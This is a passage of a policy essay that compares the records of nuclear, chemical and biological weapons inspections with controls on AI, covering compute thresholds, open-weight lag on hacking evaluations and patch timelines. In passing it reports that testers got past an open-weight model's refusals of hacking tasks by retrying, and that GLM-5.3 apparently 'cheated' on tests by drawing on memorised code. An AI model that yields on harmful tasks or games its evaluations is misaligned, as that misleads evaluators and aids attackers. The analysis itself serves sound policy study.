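The 60% uranium matters more than the other gaps. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that the IAEA and Western powers believe most of it survived the 2025 strikes. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* also says this is probable. Even if inspectors return and find the containers, they may not be able to account for all the uranium. At 60% enrichment, about 42 kg of uranium contains one significant quantity, the IAEA's rough measure of the material needed for a bomb. One bomb's worth would therefore be less than a tenth of the stock, and if that much were missing, inspectors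 might be unable to tell whether it was under the rubble or in another tunnel.

Bombing reduced Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. For anyone who thought Iran was about to build a weapon, this may have been worth the loss of inspection. But the attacks left the know-how in place, and the uranium stock that inspectors used to measure is now known only from an estimate that gets older every month. We can't yet tell whether the attacks lengthened the time Iran would need to build a bomb, because that depends on uranium and centrifuges that nobody outside Iran can count.

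### Who ended the inspections, and where the talks stand

Iran's representative told the Security Council that the blame lies with the American withdrawal in 2018, the Europeans' failure to keep their side of the deal, and the attacks on inspected sites, according to the UN transcript. In a joint statement reported by Murphy, the Western powers blame Iran for "stonewalling".

The dates support part of each account. Iran kept to the main limits for a year after the United States left the nuclear deal, but it cut back inspectors' access in February 2021, more than four years before the strikes. Damage cannot explain Iran's present refusal at every site, because the IAEA lists 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not affect. Three are reactor units at Bushehr, where inspectors still work. In the quarter to June 2026, the agency received no information about the other ten and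 had no access to them.

Iran's security objection is harder to dismiss. An inspector's report shows everyone, including anyone who might bomb the country, what it has and where it keeps it. The Business Times points out that attacks followed critical IAEA findings twice in eighteen months. The US State Department has also offered $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work. Iran complained that the reward could tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi promised to try to protect confidential information. The worry has a precedent in Iraq. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections there to eavesdrop on Saddam's government, and the inspection body involved never worked in the country again. Monitoring can reassure a country's rivals while making the country itself less safe, and a country in that position will eventually refuse to be monitored.

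A settlement looked possible for a few weeks in 2026. According to Tabnak, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on 17 June. A final deal was to decide what happened to the enriched uranium, and one option was to dilute it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Dilution would have dealt with the uranium while leaving Iran's know-how intact. Trump declared the memorandum finished on 8 July, and Iran said on 19 July that it was taking countermeasures because the United States had stopped meeting its commitments.

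In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Grossi has since suggested revisiting the Cairo agreement and returning in small technical steps. In mid-November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). Iran, backed by Russia and China, wants guarantees against further attacks first. The Western powers reply that nothing technical prevents inspections now. On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (*Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, The Times of Israel, 2026).

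While the talks are stuck, outsiders have to guess from pictures what an inspector with a right of access might quickly establish. In late November the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, described a fortified site under rapid construction inside a mountain at Behjatabad, midway between Isfahan and Natanz. The group had dated the first earthworks to within a few days in December 2025. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, it could not say what the site was for, but suggested missiles or another major weapon system and said it could not rule out a nuclear purpose.

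### Chemical weapons and biological weapons

Making mustard gas does not require an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Armies used it in 1917, and its chemistry has been in print for more than a century. If widespread know-how made monitoring pointless, we should see that most clearly with chemical weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Member states declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and destroyed them while inspectors watched. The United States finished destroying the last of the declared stocks in July 2023. The OPCW also inspects ordinary chemical plants, because a factory that makes pesticides or plastics may handle ingredients also used in weapons. These inspections make it harder to produce tonnes of a weapon unnoticed, even though they cannot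 keep the chemistry secret.

The treaty may deserve only part of the credit for the tonnage destroyed. In 1985, years before the treaty existed, Congress had told the US Army to destroy most of its ageing stock, and many generals thought gas was of little use against troops with protective equipment. Governments gave up a weapon they were already losing interest in. Still, each superpower could watch the other destroy its stock, and getting both to disarm on trust alone would have been very hard.

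Syria wanted to keep using its weapons. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships took away for destruction. OPCW specialists then repeatedly found gaps in the declaration. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint UN and OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible. Russia vetoed an extension of that investigation, and the OPCW later set up its own team, which attributed further attacks to Syrian forces. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021.

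In Syria, inspectors removed most of the chemical weapons and then detected that the state was hiding others. They could not stop the attacks, several of which used chlorine, a chemical inspectors cannot remove from circulation because cities use it to treat drinking water. But the government could have killed many more people if it had kept the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that were removed. Inspectors had also recorded the government's false statements, so they had a list of questions when Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. The new government let them in, and the OPCW estimated that there might be more than a hundred sites to examine.

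The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped create the treaty, then secretly expanded its own weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted it only in 1992.

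Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added declarations and site visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch cheats and would expose secrets belonging to drug companies and to its own defensive research. The first objection has some force, because a vessel that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy a small culture before a visitor arrives. But like Wohlstetter's objection to nuclear inspections, it does not depend on how many countries have the know-how.

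Comparing the chemical and biological weapons conventions can't isolate the effect of inspections, because the weapons differ too much. A chemical arsenal weighs thousands of tonnes, while a biological one can start from a vial, so governments adopted inspections only for chemical weapons, which were easier to inspect. The Soviet case does suggest that without agreed inspections a suspicion can remain unresolved for 13 years. Members of the biological convention set up a working group in 2022 to discuss compliance and verification, among other subjects, but by the end of 2025 it had not agreed on a verification system. In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to verify compliance using AI, but he did not explain how it would work.

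### How good the nuclear record is

Baker gives the most favourable overall assessment. He divides nuclear agreements into treaties against the spread of weapons, American-Russian limits on arms, and bans on testing. He finds that in each group the strongest monitoring system in wide use has had no known major failure and has detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker earlier systems did fail. Safeguards without the Additional Protocol missed secret plants in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, although each of those weapons programmes was discovered or ended before it produced a bomb.

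Baker's claim is accurate as worded, but a clean record is weak evidence when few have tried to cheat. A system that misses half of all serious violations has an even chance of a perfect record after one attempt, and a chance of less than 2% after six. The network that listens for nuclear explosions has detected all six North Korean tests, so its record is real evidence. The Additional Protocol's only test has been Iran, and Baker calls it "nearly untested" against secret weapons work. He also reports that in 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with the protocol, meaning it had not yet ruled out undeclared activity in them.

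Baker's way of counting also favours the current systems. Governments strengthened IAEA safeguards because Iraq had evaded the old ones, and Baker then counts Iraq as a failure of the old system. That is fair as a description of today's inspections, but the failures of first versions are more relevant to predicting how a new inspection system would perform.

Most of the discoveries came from sources other than routine inspection. Iraq's programme came to light after it lost a war, and an Iranian exile group exposed the plant at Natanz. The Stimson Center notes that Syria's reactor went undetected until it was destroyed in 2007, though Israeli intelligence evidently knew about it by then. Routine inspection deserves the main credit for exposing North Korea. Of the seven treaty members that Baker lists as having sought the bomb, only North Korea went on to get it. Baker's list is mainly a record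 of detection, and Iklé had warned that detection was not enough.

Events in Iran since 2023 have exposed a problem that his categories leave out. Inspectors there lost their access, as they had in North Korea, though nobody had defeated them technically. Even a system that detects every violation while it operates may last only as long as the inspected state permits.

All these cases drew attention because something had gone wrong or, in South Africa's case, because of an unusual confession. The Stimson Center calls the record of its own five troubled cases "unambiguous", but studying only countries that sought the bomb cannot show how many others inspections discouraged. Comparing equally skilled countries with and without comprehensive inspections doesn't settle the question either. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons,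 but they stayed out largely to keep that option. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of inspections from the wish to avoid them.

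## How AI models differ from nuclear weapons

Inspectors could do useful work in Iraq and South Africa even though engineers there knew how to enrich uranium, because a bomb also takes several kilograms of material that few people can make. Inspectors can count this material, and seal it or ship it abroad when they find it. The nuclear record is a good guide to AI only where an AI activity requires something similarly scarce that inspectors can track. This depends largely on whether the activity is training a new frontier model or using one that is already public.

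| Question | Nuclear weapons | Training a new frontier model | Using a public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a scarce input remain? | Yes, enriched uranium or plutonium | Yes, very large numbers of advanced chips | Partly, since the largest models need costly machines, but people can rent them |
| Does the required quantity fall? | Hardly, though enrichment has become cheaper | Not at the frontier, but quickly for any fixed capability | Yes, as smaller models improve |
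| Can outsiders detect new activity? | Usually at declared plants, with difficulty elsewhere | Probably, while it needs large data centres | Rarely, on a private machine |
| Can anyone act after detection? | Yes, if breakout takes long enough | Yes, while the developer has the only copy | Not against the copies, but likely targets can improve their defences |

### What the owner of a copy still needs

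Kapoor and Narayanan see no physical bottleneck in AI comparable to enriched uranium. This is slightly overstated for the largest open-weight models, because someone who has downloaded one still needs the hardware to run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* summarises a September 2026 report in which Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more AI chips for serving Kimi K3 to users. The model's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla describes the model as open but not runnable by most of the people who hold it.

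Someone with less hardware has to use a weaker model. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. Most published estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones are based on the largest open models, run on rented machines, so they understate the lag for a person with one computer at home.

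Renting computing power avoids much of this. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long attempt to attack a simulated company network at about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, an estimated $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Almost anyone can afford to try at those prices. The hosting company is still a control point because it has a customer to identify, but someone who owns enough chips does not need a host.

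Unlike uranium, which a bomb consumes, a chip that has run one attack can run another an hour later. Millions of people also use the same kinds of chip for lawful work, so possession alone is very weak evidence of misuse.

People who want to monitor AI chips the way uranium is monitored should lose confidence in that approach if, within a year or so, a model on a single chip matches the hacking results that now need a rack of them. Sceptics should be equally willing to reconsider if small models improve on general tests but keep failing at the most dangerous tasks, because the companies that rent out large machines would then still be worth monitoring.

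### How fast the requirement shrinks

The amount of uranium in a bomb has stayed roughly the same, but producing that uranium has become much cheaper, as Kemp's comparison of Oak Ridge with a school cafeteria shows. That change took decades. The computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls every year, though researchers disagree widely about how fast.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimates that the computing a model needs to reach a given score on tests of predicting text halved about every eight months, which is about a threefold improvement a year. The estimate is based on more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023, and its range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. In December 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated about sixfold a year,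 with wide uncertainty. In the same month a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit group, estimated 16-fold to 60-fold a year for what he called catch-up progress.

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A text-prediction score measures a narrow skill and misses much of what developers add later, when they train a model to reason through problems or use tools. Epoch AI's estimate covers a broader range of abilities, but researchers often have to guess how much compute was used to train a model. Catch-up progress is the saving available to a developer trying to reach a level that another developer has already reached. Such a developer can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's answers, neither of which helps the company at the frontier. The catch-up rate is therefore the most relevant to diffusion,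 but it is the least certain.

Estimates of how fast the computation needed for a given capability falls can vary greatly depending on which models are compared. In Epoch AI's data, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations and scored 147.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests. Less than seven months later, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about 86 times fewer. If that were the general trend, the computation required would fall more than 3,000-fold a year, which is not believable. Grok 4 probably used more computation than usual for its score, and Epoch AI labels its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative.

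An older example shows a slower fall in cost. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. By 2022 a company called Mosaic was advertising a model as good as GPT-3 at about one-tenth of that price. That is a fall of about 3.2-fold a year, but it includes the effect of cheaper hardware as well as better methods.

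Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it will reach 10²⁴ operations in log(100) ÷ log(r) years.

| Yearly fall (r) | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Years until 10²⁴ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1.7 |
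| 60 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 1.1 |

A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 32,000 chips, but one of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 320, which many universities and medium-sized companies could rent.

### Thresholds that stay put and thresholds that move

A rule requiring inspectors to examine every training run above 10²⁶ operations would catch the first developer to reach the capability in the example. A year later, at any of the four rates, it would miss everyone who reproduces the capability efficiently. The same threshold would have caught Grok 4 and missed Kimi K2.5, though the two had almost the same score.

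A government could lower the threshold each year to keep up. At a sixfold reduction per year, the threshold would have to fall to 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years, and Epoch AI's estimates for gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.2 are already above that. Inspectors would then have to monitor a large share of the ordinary open-weight market. Bernardi and colleagues expect the same to happen with any control tied to an absolute level of capability, and think such controls could someday extend to individual citizens.

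A threshold that follows the frontier can identify developers who might produce a new capability, but it misses those who reproduce an old one. Suppose the rule covers any training run at least a tenth the size of the largest so far, and that the largest now uses 10²⁶ operations and grows fourfold a year. After two years, the largest run uses 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations and the threshold is 1.6 × 10²⁶. Few developers can work at that scale, so the number of inspections stays manageable. But if the computation needed to reproduce a capability falls sixfold a year, matching today's largest run would then take only 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about one fifty-seventh of the threshold.

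Bernardi and colleagues think relative limits of this kind may remain feasible, provided that society also adapts to the capabilities they fail to stop. This is close to Toner's distinction between frontier and fixed-capability targets. But a moving threshold rises whether or not the training runs just below it have become safe. China's draft catalogue combines a fixed compute figure with a ranking that changes over time, so it could have the weaknesses of both fixed and moving thresholds.

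If later developers could reproduce a dangerous capability with a hundredth of the computing after about a year, there would be little case for fixed thresholds. If that took five years, as it would if the computing needed fell about 2.5-fold a year, a fixed threshold would be useful for much longer than Toner's argument suggests. The rate has to be measured for the dangerous skill itself, because the computing needed to reach a given score on general tests could fall much faster than the computing needed to develop the ability to carry out a long cyberattack.

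### How far behind open-weight models are

Estimates of training compute show who could reproduce a capability. The open-weight lag shows when anyone can download a model with that capability. This lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open-weight model matching it.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and found the most recent date when the best model in the world was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test was lenient, because an open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of repeated estimates from resampled test results. When its central score had to be higher, the lag was six months. The average gap in score was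 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Leading closed developers also don't always release their best models. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months, so on this measure the lag had grown slightly.

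In July 2026, AISI tested two Chinese models on hacking only. One set of tests gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from work for someone with a technical background but little security training to work for an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

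The other tests used simulated networks. The main network had about 20 machines and required a 32-step attack, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had few networks to test on. The networks also had no active defenders. For most of 2025 AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so open-weight models seemed to be catching up at hacking.

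AISI warned that its hacking results could not be used to draw inferences about other capabilities. This matters most for biology, because a lag in hacking does not show how soon a downloadable model could guide a novice through laboratory work. AISI also said its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jump in hacking skill by two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

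Later test results are mixed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models. TechInformed reports that in a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models.

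Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that models similar to Mythos Preview had arrived about five months after its announcement. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking skill. Even this estimate may overstate the model's ability. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which memorised code helped in about 80% of the successful runs examined. Memorised code may be much less useful against a flaw nobody has written about.

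*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent general figure for the lag between open-weight and closed models. It uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts older and newer models on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November. A figure for a single date can mislead because the lag grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Epoch AI's daily average avoids this problem.

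| Who measured it | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Combined score on many tests | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, for GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index of hacking skill | 6 to 7 months |
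| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Combined score on one long-running index | 93 days, or 64 at release |

These figures show no clear trend. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, calculated that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. In Epoch AI's averages, however, the gap widened. Among the releases for which Raschka gives figures, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, while in late 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind.

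All of these studies estimate that open-weight models lag the frontier by months, which supports the sceptics' view that denial does not last. Sceptics should concede part of their argument if secret tests, which developers cannot tune their models to, showed dangerous skills lagging by two or three years. Most of the case for delay would disappear if open-weight models began to match new frontier models on the day of release.

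### Seeing new activity

Frontier AI training may be easier to monitor than uranium enrichment, because a large training run uses far more power than a small centrifuge plant. This advantage disappears as the computation needed for a dangerous capability falls. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations draws about 45 megawatts, but a run of 10²⁴ operations over the same period draws about 450 kilowatts, which would not stand out in a commercial data centre.

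Copying a model file or removing a model's guardrails takes no unusual equipment, so these activities leave even less for monitors to find. Those guardrails are often weak. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers tried again a few times until it complied.

Finding a training run also reveals less than finding a stock of uranium. An inspector can weigh the uranium, measure its enrichment and estimate how many bombs it would make. The size of a training run gives only a rough idea of what the model can do, as Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 show. Monitoring new models therefore has to include testing them as well as counting chips, and the tests need the developer's cooperation or a law that requires it.

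An exercise could settle some of this. One team would hide a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations among ordinary commercial work in several data centres, and a second team would look for it using only the records and devices that an agreement might allow. If the second team usually found the run, sceptics would have to accept that monitoring can extend some way below the frontier. If it usually missed the run, and hiding the run cost little extra, supporters should limit their claims to the largest projects.

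### What a few months are worth

Toner values having time to prepare, which has no close equivalent with nuclear weapons. Defenders can patch most software flaws, but they have no comparable way to protect a city from a nuclear bomb.

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with Mythos Preview. It limited access at first and let selected defenders use the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything comparable. Once a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix, and everyone who uses the software has to install it.

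Large technology companies can fix software flaws quickly. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, suggest that defenders such as Mozilla and the security company Palo Alto Networks might have needed only a few weeks. Other organisations are slower. For serious flaws that attackers were already exploiting, Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* estimated that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of them after a patch came out, and that about 8% were still open after a year. Microsoft published a fix for a Windows flaw in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry worm used the same flaw to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts.

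As a rough estimate from these figures, suppose defenders need 60 days to find a flaw and write the fix. If attackers get a similar model after four months, users have about 60 days to install the fix, and about 47% of systems would still be unpatched by then. If attackers get it after seven months, users have about 150 days, and 15% of systems would still be unpatched if the number kept halving every 55 days. The real figure would be higher, because the last organisations to patch are very slow. Even so, the three extra months could protect a large share of the systems at risk.

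Delay helps less when patches are late for reasons that more time will not fix, such as a hospital scanner's manufacturer having gone out of business. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Bernardi and colleagues therefore treat limiting the damage after an attack as a separate kind of adaptation. A hospital that cannot patch its scanner can still disconnect it from the internet and keep backups.

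Preparations take much longer in biology. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that vaccines, stronger infrastructure and stockpiles all have long lead times, and they want governments to start before a dangerous model appears. If the necessary defences take three years to build, a four-month lag leaves 32 months of exposure, and one more month of lag reduces that by only 3%. If a software defence takes six months, the same extra month cuts the exposure from two months to one. The extra month could still prevent more harm in biology, since a single epidemic could be worse than a great many computer break-ins.

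The short lag strengthens Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience. They point out that governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear control system every few years. With AI, governments have to put in new effort to secure each delay.

A repeated delay may keep its value. If defenders always have models several months better than the ones attackers can download, they can use them to find the flaws attackers would exploit with the older models. Toner mentions this idea and thinks it can work to some extent in some cases. It works only for defenders who have access to the newer models and the staff to act on the findings, and a small water company may have neither.

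The most useful evidence would be a count, from Project Glasswing, of how many of the 10,000 flaws had working fixes on users' machines by the time GLM-5.3 was available. If most did, sceptics would have to admit that the five-month delay was worthwhile. If only a few hundred did, the delay mainly postponed the harm, and supporters of controls would need to explain what another delay would do differently.

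### States and small groups

Controls that hold back a small group may do nothing to a state, and the reverse is also true.

| Measure | Effect on a state with its own data centres | Effect on a small group |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on advanced chips | Can slow the training of a frontier model | Little, since the group uses models that others have trained |
| Tests before an open release | Little, since the state can train in secret or steal weights | Can decide whether the group gets the model at all |
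| Identity checks by companies that rent out chips | Little | Significant, if the model is too large for the group's own machines |
| Repairing flaws in likely targets | Makes attacks harder | Makes attacks harder |

Nuclear policy has focused mainly on states, because few other organisations could produce the material. With AI, whether states or smaller groups are the greater worry depends on the type of harm. According to TechInformed, the British and American testers judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone directed it and gave it a way in. An intelligence service already employs people who can do that, but a small criminal group may gain a new capability when the model is published.

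A company in another country may be the one deciding whether to publish a model. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If American officials had blocked Ergo's release, a criminal group could have downloaded the stronger Kimi model instead. An American rule on open releases would do little against such a group while Chinese developers publish better models, although an understanding between the two governments could change that.

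Evidence from real attacks would help more than another test score. If investigators found that unskilled attackers mostly ran large open-weight models on rented machines, sceptics would have good reason to support checks by the companies that rent out the machines. If the attackers mostly used small models on their own computers, supporters of these checks should put the money into defence instead.
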